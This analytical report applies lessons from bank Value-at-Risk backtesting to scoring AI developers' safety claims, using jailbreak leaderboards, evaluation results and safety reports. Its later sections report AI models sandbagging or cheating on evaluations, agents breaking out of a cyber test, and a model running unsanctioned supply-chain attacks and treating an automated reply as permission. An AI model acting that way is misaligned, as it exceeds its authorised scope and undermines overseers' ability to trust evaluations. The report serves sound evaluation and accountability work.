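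The Canadian banks may have done better. *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, a student paper by Chen and Zheng, reports 47 exceptions at the five largest banks over 4,340 trading days that included the crisis, against 43 expected. Chen and Zheng read the figures off graphs in annual reports and got inconsistent results from bank to bank, so the total deserves limited weight. If the total is about right, estimates that had looked far too cautious became roughly accurate during the crisis.

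### Changing what counts as a loss

A bank can also leave its VaR unchanged and improve its score by adding fees and other income to the trading result, so that fewer losses exceed the estimate.

For *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (2010), Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson read the 200 largest commercial banks' annual reports for 2005 to 2008 to see how common this was. Fewer than 6% of the banks tested their models on clean figures, hypothetical results with no fees or other income added. Only 28.2% removed profits from trading during the day, and 7.1% removed fees and commissions.

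Banks that used clean figures averaged 6.12 exceptions, compared with 3.18 for the whole sample. The traffic-light test rejected 23.5% of models when banks used clean figures and 10.8% when the figures included both fees and profits from trading during the day. Clean figures were more common at the very largest banks and in Europe, but the difference in exceptions remained after the researchers controlled for bank characteristics, risk-taking and market conditions. They roughly calculated that contaminated figures could cut an average bank's capital for market risk by 17%.

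La Caixa, a large Spanish bank, published both clean and contaminated figures. In 2007 it had eight exceptions on the clean figures (yellow zone) and three on the contaminated ones (green zone). In 2008 it had five on the clean figures and nine on the contaminated ones, because its trading during the day had become so volatile that it added more exceptions than the fees removed. Contamination therefore makes the score less reliable, since it can add exceptions or remove them, though steady fees alone can only remove them.

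Most of this was legal. US rules in the 1990s used the contaminated figure to define an exception. When US agencies proposed using clean figures in 2006, most of the leading banks agreed that the change made sense but objected that it would be extremely burdensome.

### Choosing a softer method

Banks still control their own risk estimates even when they have better data on losses. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) examines three modelling choices at 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019.

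A bank can simulate losses by replaying past price changes on its current portfolio or by using Monte Carlo simulation, which generates a wider range of random scenarios. Monte Carlo was associated with a VaR about 10% higher. A bank can calculate the ten-day VaR that capital rules require directly, or it can multiply its one-day VaR by the square root of ten, which gave a figure about 13% higher. A bank must use at least one year of historical data, and banks that used more reported a VaR about 50% higher. This last figure is less certain because almost no bank in the sample changed the length of its data, so it mostly reflects differences between banks. Banks that used more data also had more exceptions, so their higher estimates were not more accurate.

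The softer choices rarely led to penalties. Banks that used Monte Carlo had 57% fewer exceptions than the others, but the average was only 0.35 a quarter. Penalties start at five a year, or 1.25 a quarter, so a bank could move to a softer method, have somewhat more exceptions and stay in the green zone. Banks with low equity were on average about 30% less likely to choose the stricter methods. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), the later version of the paper, adds that banks with a softer simulation method reported lower market risk while their actual market risk was higher.

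Supervisors seem to have limited this where banks needed their approval to change a model. Mariathasan and colleagues found 252 approved changes, about 60% of which lowered the bank's capital requirement. Weakly capitalised banks were no more likely than others to have a looser model approved. The researchers take this as a sign that supervisors rejected some of the weak banks' applications, but they saw only approvals and had to assume that weak banks applied more often. They also found that weak and strong banks used more similar models in countries with more supervisors per bank.

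Scoring alone had less effect. Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, found that penalties made banks only slightly more likely to adopt a model with higher capital requirements, and that these models then performed worse. After the United States changed its rules in 2013 to capture more market risk, American banks reported lower risk and had more exceptions. She argues that banks would report truthfully under the Basel penalties only if they feared them more than they evidently do. She also warns that the newest rules halve the penalties, though the penalties have barely changed as a proportion of the multiplier.

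### Lessons for other scoring schemes

A penalty that arrives months later deters banks least when they are under the most pressure to understate their risk. Begley and colleagues suggest varying the penalty with how scarce capital was, both for the bank and for the whole sector, when the bank under-reported. That would strengthen the deterrent, but a supervisor might then have to impose the largest penalties on weak banks during a crisis. It may be easier to check banks more closely while the pressure lasts, for instance by requiring a bank in difficulty to get approval before changing its method.

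A bank deserves little credit for having few exceptions in calm markets. Before 2007, banks with very different models all had hardly any exceptions, so a supervisor could not tell from the count whether a bank was careful, was including fees in its trading results or had not yet faced a bad market. Begley and colleagues propose comparing each bank with the average for all banks in the same quarter, which would separate a general shock from one bank's own errors. The comparison misses errors that the banks share, and Mariathasan and colleagues report that banks' modelling choices have become more alike.

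The party being scored should also have no say in what counts as a bad outcome. La Caixa's count of bad outcomes for 2007 was either eight or three, depending on which income it included, and neither figure was false. An AI developer that decides which jailbreaks count against its safeguards would have at least as much discretion over its own count.

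## Which judgments can be scored, and what counts as contradicting them?

Scoring an AI developer's risk judgment means comparing a sentence with later evidence, which is easier to distort than the comparison of two numbers in a VaR backtest. A critic can treat any jailbreak as proof that the company was wrong, and the company can reply that it never promised perfect safeguards. Both arguments are harder to make if someone has already written down what the sentence claimed and what would refute it.

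### Five kinds of judgment

Most of the judgments in system cards and risk reports fall into five kinds, and each kind fails in its own way.

| Kind | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | The model cannot do an entry-level researcher's job | Someone gets the same model to do it |
| Safeguard claim | Attackers cannot reliably get weapons help past the filters | A universal jailbreak that works on the deployed filters |
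| Behaviour claim | The model does not tend to deceive or sabotage | Misconduct that is more frequent or more severe than the claim allows |
| Control claim | The filters run on all traffic | Any traffic on which they did not run |
| Risk rating | The risk of catastrophe is very low | Harm that the rating made very improbable, or the failure of a premise that it cannot do without |

One convincing demonstration can refute a claim that a model lacks a capability. Failed attempts can't prove the claim, however many there are, because the testers may not have tried hard enough, and failures in weak tests give it little support. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy (2026) lists shortcomings that the company found in 2024, after the policy's first year. Some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best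 of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that these omissions had led it to seriously underestimate what its models could do.

Whether evidence contradicts a safeguard claim depends heavily on the claim's adverbs. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers show their protections are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent". One person extracting one harmful answer does not refute such a claim, but a universal jailbreak that keeps working for weeks does. The scorer needs numbers to judge cases between these two, such as the share of harmful questions the model answered, the hours the attackers spent, and the days before the developer fixed the vulnerability.

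Behaviour claims are about how often a model misbehaves and in what circumstances. In its August 2026 report, as thezvi describes it, Anthropic distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which occurs across a broad range of inputs, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which occurs in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. It considers unknown severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, and is less confident about the context-dependent kind. An incident in one odd setting would count against the claim about context-dependent misalignment but not the claim about pervasive misalignment. thezvi doubts that the distinction is very reassuring, since the narrow condition might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. A scorer should record both claims so that the developer can't dismiss every incident as a special case.

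Claims about controls are the easiest to score because the developer's staff can check them against its own systems. On the contractor platforms where Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off, about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. A claim of full coverage would have been false, and showing this requires no probability estimate. But a control can run as described and still do very little. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all happened in a part of its systems where it sampled only 0.2% of activity. A claim that Anthropic monitored that part would still have been true, so the record should include how much a control covers.

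Risk ratings are the hardest judgments to score, because a year without incidents proves little and scoring a rating directly would require someone to convert its words into a probability. In practice, a scorer will mostly check the claims that support the rating.

### Filling in a claim record

A claim record needs seven fields. The example below uses a judgment about automated research and development (R&D) from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That judgment addresses the danger that AI could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that models with dangerous goals could end up doing much of the research.

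| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "not at (or very close to) the point of being able to fully automate" R&D in key domains |
| Date | February 2026, with a saved copy of the text |
| Model version | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but not Claude Mythos Preview |
| Tools and safeguards assumed | Modest improvements in the model's tools within three months; no safeguards, because the argument depends on the model's limits |
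| Stated confidence | "We believe", without a probability |
| Expiry | Anthropic gave none; the scorer uses the next risk report, in August 2026 |
| Test of failure | Anthropic gave none; the scorer asks whether Opus 4.6 can manage week-long, loosely specified research tasks as well as an entry-level Anthropic researcher |

Scorers must also decide which wording to record. The record above uses the wording from the passage where Anthropic made its argument. In the summary of the same report, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far from being able to fully automate" R&D, a stronger claim that would be contradicted sooner. Anthropic also called the risk "low" in one passage and "very low" in the section's conclusion. A scorer could reasonably use the summary instead, since more people read it, but has to choose before looking at the evidence.

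The record should include a saved copy of the report because a developer can revise it under the same title. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a risk report describes the company's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so the record should give both dates.

An expiry date limits the period that a claim covers, but evidence about that period may arrive later. If someone shows in 2027 that Opus 4.6 could already do the work in April 2026, that evidence still counts. Other claims expire at a capability level rather than on a date. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its pilot assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Such a claim expires when the company builds a model outside that scope.

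The test of failure is the field that takes the most judgment to write. The test above is based on the model's inability to manage ambiguous, week-long tasks, a weakness that Anthropic's own staff named. It would be unfair to count success on tidy programming problems as a contradiction, because Anthropic had already conceded that Opus 4.6 might be approaching entry-level researchers on well-scoped tasks with clear success criteria. Requiring the model to run a whole laboratory would be too generous to Anthropic, because it would ignore the words "or very close to". Ideally, the developer would write this field itself on the day it publishes the judgment.

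### Matching later evidence to the claim

Later evidence counts fully only if it concerns the same model version, configuration and threshold as the claim, and shows something the model could already do during the period the claim covers.

Developers do not always meet the version rule. In the February report, Anthropic supported its account of Opus 4.6's biological capabilities partly with a trial of the older Claude Opus 4, which it had not repeated on the newer model. Evidence from a neighbouring version can still be informative, depending on the result and on which model is stronger. If a stronger, newer model fails at a task, the older one probably could not do it either, but if the newer model succeeds, the scorer learns almost nothing about the older one.

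Whether a model should be tested with or without its safeguards depends on the claim being scored. Testers often remove the safeguards to see what the model can do. A success in that state is fair evidence against a claim that the model lacks a capability, but it isn't evidence about whether the safeguards work. A model that refuses every request because of its safeguards may still be capable of fulfilling them.

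The timing rule keeps developers from being judged in hindsight. People keep improving the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps, so the same model may do things next year that nobody could have got it to do this year. That doesn't make this year's judgment wrong unless the judgment included a forecast. The February judgment included one, through the survey behind it, so improvements made in the following three months count.

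Jailbreaks complicate this rule. An attack discovered in October would usually have worked in February too, because the weakness already existed and the attack is only text. But the attacker may have found it with the help of a much stronger AI model that did not exist in February. In that case, a developer that claimed its filters had no such weakness was still wrong, but one that claimed only that attackers at the time could not find one may have been right. If the filters were still in use in October, the scorer should probably read the developer's claim in the broader sense, because users still needed protection then.

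### Tests, incidents and explanations

Later evidence about AI falls into two kinds, much like a bank's hypothetical and actual trading results. When an outside laboratory repeats a developer's test on the same model under the recorded conditions, it gets something like the hypothetical result. Incidents and usage logs are closer to the actual result because they show what happened in deployment, where customers connect new tools and staff forget to switch things on.

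Controlled tests and evidence from actual use can disagree, and a scorer should keep both verdicts. Anthropic's filters may have performed well on the traffic that passed through them while offering no protection on the contractor platforms. The Basel Committee's rule of taking the worse result would also suit risk ratings, which are meant to describe the developer's actual operations. For a capability claim, the controlled test is usually better evidence, because ordinary users seldom try to push a model to its limits.

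The Committee's four classes of explanation for an exception also carry over, with some adjustment:

- The developer's process may lack basic integrity. A filter was not running, or someone miscounted the results.
- The test may have been too coarse to support the conclusion, for instance because the model had already reached the top score.
- The developer may have been unlucky, or the world may have changed in a way that few people expected. A new attack technique that defeats every company's filters in the same week belongs here.
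- Someone may have changed the deployment after the assessment, by giving the model new tools or wider access. This resembles a bank's trading during the day.

An explanation should appear next to the verdict without changing it. The burden of proof should fall on the developer, as it did on the bank in 1996, because the developer holds most of the relevant records. Changes made after the assessment are a weaker excuse than they seem, because somebody chose to make them. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to keeping its practices in line with its risk reports or tracking and reporting noteworthy deviations. A developer that makes this commitment but doesn't report a change has little basis for blaming that change for a failed judgment.

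### A scale of verdicts

A plain right or wrong would force too many decisions, so the scale needs some intermediate steps.

| Verdict | When a scorer gives it |
|---|---|
| Upheld | A test or a period of use could have shown the claim to be false, and did not |
| Weakened | Matching evidence makes the claim less likely but does not meet the test of failure |
| Contradicted | Matching evidence meets the test of failure |
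| Withdrawn | The developer retracts or replaces the judgment for the same period before anyone has met the test of failure |
| Cannot be scored | No finding could count against the claim, or nobody has made an adequate check |

Only a contradicted judgment counts as an exception. A judgment is not scored "upheld" just because no contrary evidence has appeared, since a developer could then build a good record by making claims nobody can check.

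A developer that withdraws a judgment deserves some credit for candour, but the withdrawal has to stay on the record. Otherwise a company could clear its record by retracting each doubtful claim shortly before the evidence came out. The Basel rules close a similar loophole by counting a day with missing data as an exception. In Anthropic's February rating for chemical and biological weapons, the claim that filters protected all of the company's traffic would be scored as contradicted. The overall rating would be scored as withdrawn, because the company itself raised it by a step.

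Developers can also err by being too cautious, so a scorer should record the direction of each error. If a developer says a model can help novices build a weapon, and thorough trials later find that it can't, the trials contradict that judgment. Such findings will be rarer and less certain than findings of false reassurance, because showing that a model lacks an ability takes much more work than showing that it has one. Leaving them out would repeat a flaw in the banking scheme and give an overcautious developer the same score as an accurate one.

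### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

METR's review of the February judgment on automated research shows why one verdict per claim is not enough.

Anthropic had few useful tests left for Opus 4.6. The model had reached or almost reached the top score on most tasks in one internal suite of research problems. On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold where the suite's designer thought the test could no longer rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

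When METR saw the survey questions, it found that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Anthropic would have published the same result if all sixteen had believed the chance was 40%, so a survey with these options cannot support a judgment of "very low", however honestly people answer it. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting staff write in any percentage.

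Five of the sixteen respondents had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers, since its main table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR treated the follow-ups, the framing and the small sample as minor problems. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

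METR had larger objections to Anthropic's argument. Its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work. It also objected that Anthropic had treated AI research as an early proxy for research in every other dangerous field without defending that assumption. Finally, it argued that the danger might arise without full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could accelerate enormously even if humans still chose the direction.

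Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence (METR, 2026). Its own evaluations helped persuade it, as did the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any key field. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence here, because a company that had automated its research would have had reason to boast, and competitors would have noticed the results. It would be much weaker evidence about covert sabotage or weapons work, because anyone who succeeded would keep quiet.

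METR gave separate marks for the reasoning, the information supplied and its own agreement with each claim. Three of them show how far apart these can be:

| Claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of R&D | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
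| The risk of catastrophe from this route is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR accepted the premise and the conclusion but was unsure whether the conclusion followed from the premise. It gave these marks in an updated version of its review, where it assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey. In the original review, METR considered the miscounted answer a significant problem with the information, and it recommends that people read the original. A track record should likewise score the text as the developer first published it and note the correction alongside.

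Based on the claim record above, the February judgment is upheld but scores poorly on justification. METR later suspected that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but this does not change the score because the suspicion concerned the models of mid-July.

Accuracy and justification need separate marks because they predict different things. A developer that rates every model's risk "very low" without running any tests will have a perfect accuracy record while models are weak. Its rating will be wrong for the first dangerous model, when others most need it to be right. Banks with very different value-at-risk models looked equally good before 2007 for much the same reason. A mark for justification can expose such a developer years earlier, because a reviewer can give it on the day the judgment is published.

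A score for how well a judgment was justified is only a reviewer's opinion, and METR's review depended on access that Anthropic granted. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. A careful argument can also lead to a false conclusion. Checking whether a judgment was accurate takes longer, but the result is harder for either side to dispute.

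### When the threshold moves

The rule about matching thresholds is hard to apply when a developer rewrites them between reports. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) set the threshold for automated research at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, the company clarified that it meant twice the overall progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance.

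The two readings of this ambiguous sentence could have led to opposite verdicts in February. In the survey behind the risk report, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 had raised staff productivity by 100%, or doubled it. On the productivity reading, that estimate already put the model at the threshold. On the reading Anthropic says it intended, the model was far below it, because doubling researchers' output need not double the rate of progress. METR's doubts about surveys of this sort apply to the productivity figure too, so that figure would not have settled the matter.

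By July, in version 3.4, Anthropic had two criteria for the threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Models also cross it if progress is twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Because progress compounds, doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's illustration, a baseline gain of 9 times a year becomes 81 times.

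Changing the baseline can therefore make a large difference. Suppose that progress averaged ninefold a year in the old reference period, but reached twelvefold a year in the fastest extended stretch without much AI help. A year with a hundredfold gain would pass the old threshold of 81 (9 × 9) but not the new one of 144 (12 × 12). The July wording is looser in other ways, since it is enough for Anthropic to expect a doubling, and automation only has to be a plausible cause. A scorer could not say whether the new threshold is easier or harder to cross without knowing how the capabilities would arrive.

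Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons also became harder to cross in one way and easier in another. It became harder because it now requires substituting for scarce experts rather than giving significant help. It became easier because it now includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, when before it covered only weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that. Anthropic said it made the revision to more closely track the threat it was worried about. thezvi thinks substitution for experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

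He also argues that developers should honour a threshold as written even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because they can always find a rationalisation when a release is pending. But he wants it to be possible to relax thresholds, since developers would otherwise avoid setting strict ones. A scorer doesn't have to settle this. The scorer should assess each judgment under the wording in force on the day the developer made it. If the wording has changed since the last report, the scorer should also apply the old wording to the new judgment and publish both results. Anthropic makes this possible by keeping earlier versions of its policy online with a log of changes. If a finding passes only under the new wording, readers can use the dates to judge whether the developer revised the wording to correct it or because the old wording was inconvenient.

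### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Almost no later finding could contradict that judgment. If Astra turns out to have the capabilities, OpenAI was right not to rule them out, and even if it doesn't, OpenAI may have been unable to tell at the time. The accuracy of the statement cannot be scored because it describes OpenAI's evidence rather than what the model can do.

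The justification for a "cannot rule out" judgment can still be scored. Anthropic made a similar judgment in 2025, when it applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. In one trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Plans written with Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those written without it 25%, a ratio of 2.53, which was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. But the 63% had a margin of plus or minus 13 points. Even if the 25% is exact, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to about 3.0, so the trial could not exclude a ratio above the threshold. All the participants made critical errors, which was reassuring, but "cannot rule out" was still a fair account of what Anthropic knew.

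A developer could abuse the phrase by attaching it to every model, much as a bank can avoid exceptions by inflating its VaR. The bank, however, must then hold extra capital. A developer takes on a comparable burden only if it also adds safeguards or delays the release, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did, so the record should state what action accompanied the wording. It should also include a probability and the test that would settle the question. A claim such as "We think there is a one-in-five chance that this model has crossed the threshold" can be scored, at least together with others like it. A developer is overcautious if later tests confirm hardly any of its precautionary findings, and is probably recognising dangers late if they confirm nearly all of them.

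Developers can also build caution into an ordinary rating. According to thezvi, Anthropic argued in the August report that the risk from misalignment was very low, but assigned a rating of "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Axios reports that the company wrote that it was less confident about its unreleased Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. The assigned rating is harder to contradict than the one Anthropic argued for. A scorer should record both, because the argued rating shows how well the company understands its models and the assigned one shows how much it allowed for error.

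## Where have later tests contradicted claims about capabilities and safeguards?

Outside testers can check some claims within days of a release, because anyone with access to a model can try to get it to do a task or answer a request it should refuse. In 2025 and 2026, their results often differed greatly from the developers' own. Few of these results contradicted a developer's judgment, often because the developer had claimed too little for them to contradict or had made the claim about a different model.

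### Scores that rose with better elicitation

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that developers often elicit much less capability from their models in tests than they could. He said his examples were cherry-picked because companies publish too little about how they elicit capabilities to allow a systematic comparison.

In early 2025 Anthropic claimed that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It also tested the model on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 and the earlier Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21. METR had already got a score of 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly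 comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic didn't explain why.

METR's result weakens the claim but does not contradict it, because METR tested an older model on a different kind of task. Sonnet 3.7 is unlikely to have been only half as good as its predecessor, so Anthropic's score of 0.24 probably understated what Sonnet 3.7 could do. The claim should lose marks for justification because METR's higher score was available when Anthropic made the claim.

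Meta made a larger error when it reasoned that its cyber tests ruled out dangerous capabilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still thinks the model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion may have been correct even though its tests didn't support it.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, giving the model one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Allowing more attempts should raise the score substantially. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The higher figure is more relevant when the user can easily tell which attempt worked, as programmers often can. A claim record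 should therefore state how many attempts the model had.

Testers still had trouble eliciting models' full capabilities in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent can use changes both the agent's measured capability and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

The number of attempts matters in AISI's results too. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a corporate network in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, even though a developer could truthfully report that the model usually failed.

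Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, argued in 2026 that tests of whether models can act covertly are weak because the models are probably aware of being tested and could be underperforming on purpose. Bank supervisors never had this problem, because being watched doesn't change how much money a trading portfolio loses. Scores can also be too high, because a model that cheats may get credit for a skill it lacks. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

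### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Evidence about safeguards is easier to compare across companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four developers for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. They ran 1,500 attacks against each model in June and July. They assembled 1,000 at random from a pool of 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources, and an experienced attacker put together the other 500.

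The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got substantial harmful help on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on a small sample of requests and ran the full set only if the attack worked on at least half of the sample.

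| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The totals are 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three-quarters of the expert-guided attacks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating real prices.

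The counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. Automated graders decided whether each response was harmful, and people checked a sample of 600 responses. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not successful jailbreaks, far too few to produce the 54 successes out of 72 that a universal jailbreak requires. But they missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If that rate was the same for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of the requests to be credited with 54 successes.

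The two zeros apply only to fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues did not test methods that adjust an attack to the model's replies, which cost more but can work better against strong defences. FAR.AI warns in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that a model with no universal jailbreak is not certified secure. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a successful jailbreak may not have given an attacker anything that works.

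### What had the developers claimed?

Grok 4.5's result is alarming, but it counts as an exception only if it contradicts something xAI had said. In the summer of 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, said that its models refused almost all harmful requests even without filters, answering none by default and 1% with a jailbreak. The July 2026 results would contradict a similar claim about Grok 4.5 in every domain except perhaps biology, where the expert-guided attacks produced no universal jailbreaks. But xAI was describing models that it had released a year earlier, so under the matching rule the results can't contradict its claim.

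Google DeepMind gave even less detail in its 2025 report on safeguards, which contained almost no information about how they worked or how strong they were. Gemini's 249 jailbreaks do not count against that report because they contradict no claim the company made, so the report should be marked "cannot be scored".

This result is awkward because a developer can avoid exceptions by making no claims. Scorers can limit the problem by publishing the share of important questions on which each developer made no scoreable claim. For someone choosing a model, the leaderboard deserves more weight here than the track record because it measures the safeguards themselves.

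In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for layered safeguards, with some evidence of the safeguards' strength. A claim that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist common fixed attacks would be upheld, because FAR.AI's test could easily have disproved it but did not. The test cannot settle whether the safeguards resist skilled attackers who adapt.

AISI's work is more relevant to such attackers. In December 2025, AISI reported that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, although one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's tests, Davies said the time needed to jailbreak a model rose from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and he attributed the gains to investment in safeguards.

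In 2026, AISI's testers took about six hours to find a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, after which the model gave dangerous answers to every malicious prompt they had prepared, Digital Today reported. A couple of months later, FAR.AI tried its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. These results can both be right, because AISI's testers had time to look for a weakness in one model while FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks, and OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests.

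AISI's result would contradict a claim that skilled attackers cannot get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. It would not contradict a claim that most people with a list of known tricks will fail. A claim that the safeguards are "difficult" to circumvent would be harder to score, because six hours is a long time for a curious teenager but very little for an organised group.

OpenAI's claims about its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, are mostly comparisons with the previous model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence is a fixed set of attacks that OpenAI built to defeat earlier models. Sol was bound to do badly on these, as OpenAI acknowledges, so they exaggerate Astra's improvement. A separate set of automated attackers, which adapted over several turns and which OpenAI kept out of Astra's training,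 provides fairer evidence. FAR.AI's test could not have confirmed the improvement because Sol already had the best possible score on it.

OpenAI also reported that Astra withstood 99.79% of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for Sol. Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for attacking AI systems, tested both models on a harder collection of such attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated that attackers would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time and against Sol 27.0% of the time. This supports OpenAI's claim of an improvement, but a reader who saw only the 99.79% figure might expect attacks to succeed much less often than Gray Swan estimated. A record of either figure should include the number of attempts and how the testers chose the attacks.

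### Did Astra stay within its limits?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better aligned than Sol and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". AISI tested Astra before its release and, on 28 September, published results that suggest the opposite.

AISI gave AI agents a simulated security test and looked for attacks on software outside its scope. It was particularly interested in supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people then install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own tests had shown large improvements:

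| Tester and setting | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: very hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut | A substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: office tasks with a warning or barrier | An attempt to work around it | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: coding agent whose command a monitor has blocked | An attempt to get around the block | 5% | 0% |
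| OpenAI: workplace software, without instructions on when to ask permission | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| AISI: simulated security test | A completed supply-chain attack outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

A difference in safeguards does not explain the conflict. AISI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and OpenAI also ran its tests of forbidden behaviour without its production safeguards. Astra's greater skill may explain some of it, because AISI's figure counts attacks that succeeded. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra averaged 59% on a set of cyber scenarios where Sol averaged 27%. Sol may have tried more attacks than it could finish. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than Sol, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

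The choice of tests matters too. OpenAI designed the first test in the table after its agents broke out of a cyber evaluation in July, and Sol was known to be weak in such situations. Such a test is a sensible way to check that a company has fixed an old problem, but it is less likely to find a new one. AISI similarly wrote that a full assessment requires spotting failures that have not occurred in earlier models.

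Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target even after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only certain local systems were in scope. OpenAI could argue that the earlier instructions were unclear. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and it sometimes took the automated reply, which told it to use its best judgment, as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

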